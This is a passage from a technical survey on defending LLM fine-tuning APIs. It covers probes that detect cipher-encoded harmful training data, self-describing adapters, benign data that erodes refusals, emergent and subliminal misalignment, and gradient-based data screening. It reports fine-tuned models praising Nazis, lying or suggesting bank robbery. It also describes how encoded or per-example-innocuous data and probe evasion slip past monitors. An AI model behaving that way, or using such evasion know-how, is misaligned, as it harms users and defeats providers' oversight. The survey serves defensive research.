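Youstra and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. Their benchmark, CIFR, measures whether a monitor can catch harmful encoded prompts without disrupting honest customers. They tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each dataset. The evaluation used seven models tuned on harmful data in different codes, six tuned on harmless data, and 57 more tuned on harmless data that each covered one subject of a general-knowledge test. The harmless data included general chat, protein science and answers from stronger models.

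Every customer's job changes the model's weights, so a probe fitted to one tuned model might fail on the next. The researchers therefore trained one probe on activations from many tuned models. The probe's training data included four of the seven codes. Of the three held-out codes, two were new variants from two families the probe had trained on, and one came from a new family.

The probe was compared with three other monitors: OpenAI's public moderation tool, an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, and the fine-tuned model judging its own input. The instructions for Claude and the fine-tuned model included an explicit warning about encoded messages, with examples. All the encoded test prompts were harmful, so a monitor's accuracy on them is the share it detected.

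| Code | Moderation tool | Claude Sonnet | Tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In probe training, visibly encoded (three codes) | 0% | 100% | 99.7–99.9% | 100% |
| In probe training, resembles English | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Held out, new variant, visibly encoded | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Held out, new variant, resembles English | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Held out, new family, visibly encoded | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

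The moderation tool was useless here, as expected from the argument about thresholds. The probe averaged 98.5% on the three held-out codes, but Claude and the tuned model did slightly better on the two that were visibly encoded. Because Claude was instructed to mark anything doubtful as unsafe, it could have reached 100% just by noticing that the text was scrambled. The probe's advantage was on codes that resemble English, where the text shows few visible signs of encoding.

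Missing 3% of the encoded examples hardly matters when a training file contains hundreds of them. False positives matter more. On the honest models, which were tested with a mix of ordinary task prompts and plainly worded harmful requests, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time. It scored at least 99.9% on both sets of protein data, which is encouraging for customers with specialized material. Youstra and colleagues describe the probe's false-positive rates as "low to moderate". In their plots, the probe detected more harmful prompts with fewer false positives than the other monitors did, both on average and on each monitor's worst code.

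However, the benchmark contains no harmless encoded prompts. The researchers trained the probe to separate harmful prompts on the code-tuned models from harmless prompts on the honest models, so a probe that reacted to encoding instead of harm could also do well on the encoded tests. The plain-text results show that the probe can recognize harm in ordinary language, but not that it can tell an encoded recipe from encoded weapon instructions. If it can't, it only detects suspicious data, which creates problems for honest customers. Testing it on harmless prompts in each code would show whether it can make this distinction.

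How well the probe transfers also depends on its training data. When Youstra and colleagues trained it on plain text alone, it did poorly on unfamiliar codes. Adding one family of codes improved it greatly, and each further family helped a little more. A provider would therefore need to build its own collection of models fine-tuned on encoded data and keep adding to it.

One probe may also miss some harmful content. The researchers removed the pattern of activations that their first probe had used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this hundreds of times. The probes stayed nearly perfect for about 100 rounds and did better than chance until about round 300. Harmful content evidently leaves many separate traces in the activations, so a provider could run several probes that rely on different traces.

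Youstra and colleagues didn't test whether the probe still works when customers deliberately try to evade it. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that models that leak secrets could be trained to evade probes, but that a different set of test prompts restored detection in all five models. Evasion would probably be harder on a hosted service, because customers can't see the activations.

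### Getting the tuned model to describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviors, then trained one additional adapter that makes each copy describe its behavior when asked. A provider can attach this adapter to a customer's model and ask the model what it has learned. The method suits hosted services well because one provider may tune thousands of models from the same base.

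The researchers tested the adapter on nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on encoded harmful data, though the adapter's own training had included no encoded data. A separate step condensed the answers into five guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Overall, 57.8% of runs succeeded, and seven of the nine models had at least one success in five runs. The answers revealed that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but they never mentioned the encoding.

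These results are weaker than the probe's, but the two tests aren't comparable. The probe checks one prompt at a time and someone has to supply prompts in the right code, whereas the adapter needs only ordinary questions in plain English. The adapter's false-positive rate is the main uncertainty, because the test on encoded data included no honestly tuned models. In a separate test for models that hide their abilities, the adapter wrongly reported hidden abilities in 15.8% of answers from models that weren't hiding any. A provider should therefore use the adapter's answers to decide which jobs to investigate, and shouldn't reject a job because of a single answer.

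### Findings on more capable models

The basic weakness has outlasted GPT-4. Egler and colleagues reproduced it in 2025 with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI still lets some existing customers tune.

Larger models also seem more vulnerable to encoded training data. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-4 could learn their code well enough to be useful, while GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't. Youstra and colleagues found that the gap between open models' performance in plain text and in encoded text shrank as the models grew. This trend doesn't hold for every kind of harmful tuning, since Li and colleagues found that the success of the attacks they tested depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with size.

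Better models help the defender too. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, is better than GPT-4 at decoding encoded data. Shenoy and colleagues found that self-reports also become more accurate as models get larger. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the share of accurate reports on unfamiliar behaviors rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion.

The evidence for probes is older and narrower, because the CIFR results all come from one 70-billion-parameter model released in 2024. That model could not learn the two most complicated codes the researchers tried, but a newer one might, so a provider would have to retrain its probes for each base model and test them on harder codes.

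## Training data that looks harmless but weakens safety

Some datasets weaken a model's safety even though they are in plain language and contain nothing that a content filter looks for. This makes them harder to spot than encoded data, which usually looks strange and which a capable model can often decode. Training on ordinary data can accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training on one narrow task, such as writing bad code, can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. A dataset can also teach a model something that appears in none of its examples, through a pattern across many of them.

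### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues also tuned models on three datasets an honest customer might use. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images. They trained for one epoch and repeated their test of 330 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst harmfulness score.

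| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt. All five tuned models became less safe, but the decline was much smaller than after training on ten harmful examples. Responses to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a safety test that covers only a few kinds of harm could miss much of the decline.

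The effect also appears in newer models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contained no safety-related questions. They ran each combination five times and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially in every case, but results varied noticeably with the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training, even when the data and settings were identical. After four epochs on Dolly, one copy of Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%.

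*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion. Tuning substantially increased each model's harmfulness score, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fairly high learning rate may account for part of the increase.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the training process itself does the damage by training Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This did far less harm than training on the original answers, and one epoch on the self-written Dolly answers made the model slightly safer. The main cause therefore seems to be new content or a new format. If so, an insurer whose house style is very different from the base model's faces more risk than one whose examples already sound like the model.

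The tuned model still seems to recognize harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) compares models' activations before and after harmless tuning and finds that harmful and harmless prompts remain clearly separable. However, the tendency to comply increases. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal has to begin in those tokens, and thousands of examples that go straight to a helpful answer may be enough to change them.

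Content filters can do little to stop harmless-looking training data from weakening safety. A request to shorten a paragraph, followed by a shorter paragraph, isn't harmful by any reasonable standard, and a provider that rejected such examples would lose most of its customers.

### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The tuned model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, sometimes praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow task to general misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

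An emergently misaligned model can suggest harm to someone who asked an innocent question, whereas a model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives the example of a GPT-4o model tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

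The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for showing interesting behavior, but 6% of the time on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to find what caused the broad misalignment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone isn't enough to cause it. They suggested that the insecure answers imply bad intent only when the user hasn't asked for insecure code. This is another reason for a filter to score each answer together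 with its prompt.

The teaching dataset, which had served as a control, was later found to cause some misalignment itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and put the test questions in a classroom setting that resembled the training data. The model then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

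Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every wrong-answer dataset caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer would find them harder to spot.

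The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, which is good evidence that it doesn't come from a model losing its tendency to refuse. Reinforcement fine-tuning also produced the effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Because malicious characters are more likely to give bad advice, training on bad advice makes the model more like them in other ways too. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that fits this account. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, with rival explanations based on the intent implied by the data or on the training process.

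Emergent misalignment also varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Both were among the largest models. Three others showed it in one run. In most of the affected runs, it appeared only after the model had learned nearly all of the coding task.

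*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments that produced misalignment, but the results were very sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in answer length turned out to explain most of the improvement. The size of the misalignment effect in any one experiment is therefore somewhat suspect, though several groups have now found the effect in GPT-4o.

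Mixing harmless data with harmful data can hide the misalignment that the harmful data causes. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format. A provider that tests only with general questions could easily approve such a model.

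Screening examples individually has a better chance of working here than with ordinary data, because each insecure program or piece of bad advice is itself flawed. A security scanner could catch many of the programs. But the content filters described earlier screen for violence, hate and similar harms, and nothing in Microsoft's or OpenAI's guides suggests that the filters check whether car-maintenance advice is correct.

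### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, first shown by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue sequences of numbers. A student model trains on these sequences. When asked about animals, the student then favors cats more than it did before training.

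In one version of the experiment, reported in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student gave the cat answer about 20 times as often as an untrained copy. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits also pass through code and written-out reasoning, even after filtering. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Cloud and colleagues' finding that misalignment can spread from teacher to student too. The student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for the teacher's own trait can miss part of the change.

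In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the trait passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. Their mathematical argument is that if both start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights.

Subliminal learning now looks less dependent on a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and even architecture. Those models hadn't had any chat training, so the results may not carry over to the models that customers tune. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* still describes the effect as most consistent when both models share a base model. A shared base is therefore best treated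 as the main risk factor, though its absence doesn't guarantee that the data are safe.

Customers of a hosted service could easily meet this condition by accident. For example, the insurer might use its current tuned model to write practice letters, then fine-tune the same base model on those letters to make a replacement. If the current model has picked up a bad trait, the replacement might inherit it, and nobody would find the trait by reading the letters.

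### The limit on per-example screening

Some harmful datasets would pass even a perfect check of each example on its own. Suppose a bank tunes a model to decide borderline loan applications, which a reasonable loan officer could decide either way. In a fair dataset, about half of the borderline applicants from each of two districts get loans, while in a biased one, everyone from one district gets a loan and nobody from the other does. No single decision is wrong, but a model trained on the biased dataset will discriminate. If half of the biased datasets favor the northern district and half favor the southern one, a random example from a biased dataset looks exactly like a random example from a fair one.

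Let X be a random example and T any test that looks at one example at a time. If single examples have the same distribution in harmful and harmless files, then

P(T flags X | harmful file) = Σₓ P(X = x | harmful file) · 1[T flags x]

= Σₓ P(X = x | harmless file) · 1[T flags x] = P(T flags X | harmless file)

The term 1[T flags x] is 1 if the test flags the example x and 0 if it doesn't. The first line adds up the probabilities of all the examples that the test flags. The second line replaces the harmful distribution with the harmless one, which is identical by assumption. The detection rate therefore equals the false-positive rate for every possible test, whereas with encoded text this is true only for classifiers that can't read the encoding. A better classifier can't help, because no single example contains the harm.

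Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, demonstrated such a gap on OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service.

Counting approvals by district makes the bias in the loan file obvious. With 20 borderline applicants from each district, the chance that a fair file would approve every northerner and reject every southerner is less than one in a trillion. Counting works because the decisions within a biased file are related to each other. If every example in both harmful and harmless files were drawn independently from the same distribution, the files as wholes would be statistically identical. They would then train the same kinds of model, so there would be no extra harm to detect.

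In practice, harmful and harmless data may differ slightly in each example. If a student model learns a preference for cats from a teacher model's number sequences, those sequences must differ somehow from an ordinary model's. Suppose a score averages 0.05 standard deviations higher on harmful examples than on harmless ones, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A test on single examples with a 1% false-positive rate would detect only about 1.1% of the harmful ones. At the same false-positive rate, a test on the average score of a file of 10,000 independent examples would detect more than 99% of harmful files, because an average varies less by chance as the file grows.

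That calculation understates the provider's difficulty because it assumes that the provider knows which score to compute and that all honest files have the same average. Honest customers' data differ in thousands of ways, most of them much larger than 0.05 standard deviations. Davies and colleagues also expect tests across many examples to be difficult, because training files can be very large and a customer's later requests can include many unrelated, harmless ones.

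A provider can still test whole datasets in other ways, such as by using gradients to rank examples by their likely effect on safety. It can also change the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in the training answers or paraphrasing the text destroys the hidden signal. Paraphrasing would be unacceptable to a customer who wants to teach the model an exact style or format, but it might suit some machine-written data.

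Testing the tuned model avoids the need to find the cause in the data. A model that answers more harmful requests than its base model has become less safe, whether the customer trained it on Dolly or on openly harmful data. The main weakness is that the test may not include the prompts that reveal the problem, such as those in Dubiński and colleagues' code-like format. Looking inside the model may help. Wang and colleagues found that the internal pattern they associated with misalignment became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which none of their test questions produced a misaligned answer.

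A provider can use an account's history to find connections that don't appear in any single file. It can see whether a customer's training data came from a model tuned on its service, and whether several jobs make sense only in combination. If the base model is closed, a teacher model with the same base weights normally has to run on the developer's machines or a cloud partner's, so there should be some record of it.

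### How common and how serious these cases are

A skeptical provider could object that Alpaca and Dolly are research datasets, that no business would deliberately offer bad car advice, and that real customers rarely do much damage. Audits of published models partly support this objection. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared publicly shared fine-tuned models against the original developers' safety-trained versions. The average safety score was 4.9 points lower in a group of eight models based on Llama-3.2-1B, but did not fall in a group of four based on Qwen3-1.7B.

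One of the eight models in the Llama average was Meta's original model from before its safety training, so it had no refusals to lose. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. A model whose publisher had apparently removed its refusals on purpose lost only 1.9 points, which suggests that this score isn't very sensitive to refusals. Han and Takahashi also chose their models for variety, so a provider can't use the averages to estimate how often ordinary tuning jobs weaken safety.

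The spread is more informative than the average. One of the Llama models scored 6.2 points better than Meta's safety-trained version and another scored 14.2 points worse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) finds a similar range among medical models. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Tuning for a specialized task therefore doesn't always weaken a model's safety, but a provider can't rule that out from the subject of the data. The provider also can't rely on an earlier test of the same dataset, because Fraser and colleagues' results changed so much with the random seed.

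Some of the loss is also milder than it looks from the percentages. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama sometimes "fulfilled" a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless reply. Mistral's replies were more worrying because some were highly toxic, although their average toxicity was fairly low. Either result might be tolerable in an internal tool that sorts invoices, but a few very bad answers could do real harm if they came from the high-school chatbot that Qi and colleagues imagined.

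Emergent misalignment is probably much rarer in models tuned by honest customers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, behavior tests showed mild misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, and few companies have training data that poor. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. However, larger models tend to be more susceptible. The open-weight models with consistent misalignment all had more than 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, which some customers can still tune, has shown the effect repeatedly.

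The risk from subliminal learning is the hardest to judge, because most experiments give the teacher model its trait through instructions or by directly altering its activations. A customer's teacher would more likely have acquired its trait through fine-tuning, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites evidence that students inherit less from fine-tuned teachers.

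## Predicting a dataset's effect on safety

Effect-based screening estimates how training on a set of examples would change the model, whatever the examples are about, so it could flag damaging data that look as harmless as Alpaca's everyday instructions. A provider can make this estimate before it runs a job because it has the model's weights and can calculate the direction in which each example would change them. Researchers have mostly used such estimates to find and remove the worst examples in a file, but a provider could also use them to warn a customer or decide which jobs need closer testing.

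### The first-order estimate

Let S(θ) be the safety loss of a model with weights θ, meaning its average loss on a set of refusals to harmful requests. A lower value means the model is more likely to refuse. The gradient ∇S(θ) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the ordinary training loss on a customer's example z. One training step of size η moves the weights against the gradient of that loss:

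θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

For a small step, the change in the safety loss is roughly its gradient times the movement:

S(θ′) − S(θ) ≈ ∇S(θ) · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇S(θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If it is positive, a training step on z also lowers the safety loss, so the example helps safety. If it is negative, the example harms safety.

Suppose a model has only two weights, both equal to 1, and S = θ₁² + θ₂²/2. Then ∇S = (2, 1). Take a step size of 0.01 and two training examples:

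- Example A has the gradient (1, 3). The dot product is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5, so the estimated change in safety loss is −0.05. A helps.
- Example B has the gradient (−2, 1). The dot product is 2×(−2) + 1×1 = −3, so the estimated change is +0.03. B harms.

The exact changes are −0.0495 and +0.0305, so the estimate is accurate for a step this small. The calculation does not depend on whether B looks harmful to a reader, so B could be a recipe.

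### Similarity to known harmful and safe examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, turned this estimate into a way of ranking harmless-looking data. They started with ten requests about illegal activities, each paired with one harmful answer and one safe answer. They averaged the gradients of the harmful answers into one vector, g_harm, and those of the safe answers into another, g_safe. Then they calculated the gradient g(z) of every training example, scaled it so that short answers wouldn't dominate, and scored it:

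score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

A high score means that a training step on z should make harmful answers more likely and safe answers less likely. The researchers used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a refusal would begin.

To check the ranking, they tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and gave it 520 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst harmfulness score, which was 0% for the untuned model.

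| 100 examples used for training | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Random choice | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Lowest scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The score clearly identified damaging examples in both datasets. It was less reliable at identifying safe ones. The lowest-scoring Dolly examples did more harm on average than randomly chosen ones, although the results varied a lot between runs.

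Calculating a gradient requires a backward pass through the model, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass that processes the text. Activations need only the forward pass. He et al. also ranked examples by comparing activations at the last token, which worked well on Alpaca. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the ranking was backwards: the 100 examples most similar to harmful data led to a rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 least similar.

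Later methods choose more carefully which activations to compare. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) first looks for the layer that matters most for refusals. It strengthens and weakens each layer by 10% and 20% and counts how often the model refuses 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time. In Llama 3 8B, layer 13 had the largest effect. LARF then averages that layer's activations over 100 harmful answers and over 100 refusals to the same requests. A training example's score is its similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the refusal average.

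*DataShield* scores training examples using a direction instead of two averages. It subtracts the average activations for refusals from those for harmful answers to the same 100 requests, which gives a vector pointing toward compliance. Each example's score is how much further its answer lies along this vector than the answer the model would have given. The method estimates the position of the model's answer from the last token of the prompt, to avoid generating an answer for every example.

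*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also uses gradients, but compares them with the weight changes produced by actual training. The researchers tune one copy of the model toward safe answers and another on harmful ones, and record how each copy's weights change. An example gets a high risk score if a single training step on it would move the model toward the harmful copy and away from the safe one. Training the two copies takes some work, but a provider could reuse them for every job on the same base model.

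Scoring a dataset now takes little enough compute that it shouldn't deter a provider. Li and colleagues timed several methods on Alpaca, which has about 52,000 examples, using Llama 3.1 8B and A100 GPUs. The gradient method of He and colleagues took 12 GPU-hours, or about 0.8 seconds per example, while LARF took half an hour, or 0.035 seconds per example.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed for gradients to about 0.03 GPU-seconds per example. They calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the model and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, which let them score 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Some of the speed came from newer chips and a scoring model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that gradients are now as fast to compute as activations.

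### How much safety filtering preserves

A ranking can pick out the worst examples and still protect a customer's model poorly, because the other examples in the file also make the model less safe. *DataShield* tested this with 10,000 random examples from each dataset. Each method removed the 20% it scored as riskiest, and the researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The table shows how often the tuned model gave harmful answers to DirectHarm4, a set of requests on subjects where tuned models do especially badly. GradSafe is another gradient method, and SEAL trains a separate ranking model.

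| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| All 10,000 examples | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| After GradSafe | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| After He and colleagues' gradient method | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| After SEAL | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| After LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% |
| After DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% |

The best filter prevented a little over half of the damage on Alpaca and a little under half on Dolly. This helps, but the model fine-tuned on filtered Dolly data still gave harmful answers about four times as often as the original model, so a provider couldn't serve it just because the data had passed through the filter.

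The benefit was smaller on specialized data. Li and colleagues tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on code, medical questions and math, after removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples. Compared with random removal, LARF lowered the rate of the most harmful answers by 0 to 6 percentage points, with almost no reduction on the math jobs. Task scores stayed within 0.7 points of those after random removal, so the filter had little effect on task performance, at least on average.

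Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a large public dataset used to turn raw language models into assistants, and tested the tuned models against automated jailbreak attacks. Removing the riskiest 20% of examples cut one attack's success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 11.7% of the time after training on all the data, 9.7% after random removal and 7.0% after filtering. Compared with training on all the data, filtering lowered none of the 8B model's six task scores by more than one point. However, removing 20% of the data is harder for a company with only 50 training examples than it is with Tulu 3, where the filter removed 190,000.

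The comparisons between methods are somewhat suspect because each paper finds that its own method works best. The method from He and colleagues has the longest record of tests by other researchers, and in both later comparisons it helped much less than the newest method. Reddy and colleagues found that it changed the success rate of the same attack by less than three points on each of their four models.

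### Influence functions

The first-order estimate describes a single step, but customers train for many. Influence functions estimate what happens if training runs until the model fits the data as well as it can. Let H be the Hessian, a table that describes how the training loss curves in every direction. Giving example z a little extra weight ε in the training data moves the final weights by about −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), so the safety loss changes by about

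−ε ∇S · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ shrinks movement in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving there would quickly raise the loss on the other training examples. This can change whether an example is predicted to help or harm safety. Suppose the training loss in the two-weight model has a curvature of 4 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns example B's gradient from (−2, 1) into (−0.5, 2). Its dot product with ∇S is now −1 + 2 = 1, so B improves safety in the long run even though its first step reduces it.

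A provider needs the same inputs as for gradient similarity, plus an estimate of the curvature. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate it from compressed gradients. According to Reddy and colleagues, a 2026 method called LoRIF does this for models with 70 billion parameters. This shows that the calculation is possible at a useful size, but not that it predicts safety damage well. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies influence functions to the related problem of making models less toxic.

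Reddy and colleagues based their method on LoRIF but dropped the curvature correction, arguing that they only needed a ranking. However, the correction can also change a ranking, as Example B shows. Their filter still worked, which is a reasonable defense of dropping the correction, but it is unclear how much a full influence function would have improved the filter.

### A short trial run

A provider can avoid most of this mathematics by training a copy of the model on the data and testing it. The provider attaches a fresh adapter to the base model, trains it for a limited time with the customer's settings, and sends the same harmful requests to the copy and the original. If the copy answers many more of them, the data probably make the model less safe.

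A trial run that passes over the file once takes about as much compute per example as calculating a full gradient for each one, because both require a forward and a backward pass. Testing the model afterward means generating a few hundred answers, regardless of the file's length. Unlike the scoring methods, a trial run trains on the examples together, so it can reveal effects that depend on their combination. But it gives only one result for the whole file, so the provider would have to retrain on parts of the file or add a scoring method to find the cause.

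A trial on a small sample can seriously underestimate the damage. In the *DataShield* experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the DirectHarm4 requests before fine-tuning, 26% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and 62% after training on 10,000 with the same settings. The smaller run would have revealed a problem but shown less than a third of the increase found in the larger one.

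Short trials are also risky because safety can collapse late in training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that when Qwen3-8B was tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights at first moved quickly in a harmful direction, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Emergent misalignment also tends to appear late, and mainly in very large models, so a trial on a smaller model could miss it.

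Using the start of the real job as the trial may take the least extra compute. The provider would test an early checkpoint and stop the job if refusals had already weakened. A customer with safe data would lose only the time the test takes, but the provider would still have to test the finished model.

### Where the estimates break down

A file's first-order score is the sum of its examples' scores, so if every example scores zero, the file does too, regardless of their combined effect. In the two-weight model, an example with the gradient (1, −2) has a dot product of zero with ∇S, and one training step on it raises the safety loss by only 0.0003. But 100 steps in that direction move the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 3) and raise the safety loss from 1.5 to 4.5. The late collapse in Qwen3-8B looks like a larger version of this problem.

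The estimate also depends on the model's state when the provider calculates it. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could connect insecure code to the broad misbehavior it causes. They measured how often a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one, so 50% is no better than guessing. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figure was 43% before tuning on insecure code and 87% afterwards. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose only from 55% to 60%.

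A provider that screens with the untouched base model would therefore have missed the connection, and would probably miss encoded data for the same reason. Calculating the gradients on a copy from a trial run might help, but the Mistral result also relied on that model's own misaligned answers. When the researchers scored the examples with the tuned Qwen model and used Mistral's answers as the reference, the figure fell to 25%, which is worse than guessing.

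Every similarity method depends on its reference examples. When He and colleagues left out the safe answers, their Dolly ranking reversed, and the lowest-scoring examples did about ten times as much harm as the highest-scoring ones. The choice of harmful requests also affects which examples score highest. When the references were about illegal activities, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples asked for lists, and when they were about hate speech, 32 were math or unit conversions.

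LARF's reference requests covered broadly the same kinds of harm as its safety tests, so it might do worse on a harm missing from the reference set. The biased loan file described earlier is one such case. Gradients could reveal the bias, because approvals for one district would all push the model the same way, while the effects of examples in a fair file would largely cancel out. But the provider would need a reference set about lending discrimination, and a standard collection of dangerous requests wouldn't cover that.

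Filters may also remove useful data because of its format. About 28% of Alpaca's answers are laid out point by point, but the share was 87% among the 1,000 that LARF scored as riskiest for Llama 3.1. A furniture company that trains a model on assembly instructions could lose most of its data. Such data can make a model less safe. He et al. found that training on 100 randomly chosen lists led to a harmful-answer rate of 39.4%, and 100 math problems to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random Alpaca examples. But the customer still needs the lists, and average task scores can hide the loss of one skill.

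The methods flag different formats as risky. LARF and *DataShield* mostly pick out long answers. In six of the 11 largest subsets of Reddy and colleagues' data, the examples their filter removed were clearly shorter than those it kept. The filter also tended to remove math solutions in which a program crashed and the model recovered, which a customer building a coding assistant might want to teach. Some of these patterns probably reflect the scoring method more than how dangerous the examples are.

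The filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two Tulu subsets built to make models safer, but only 20% of the data overall. One of the examples it removed was a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Reddy and colleagues used only harmful answers as their reference, so a refusal on the same subject may have looked similar. This might also explain why removing more data eventually raised the jailbreak success rate. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell from 38% to 30% when they removed 20% of the data, but was 39% when they removed 40%.

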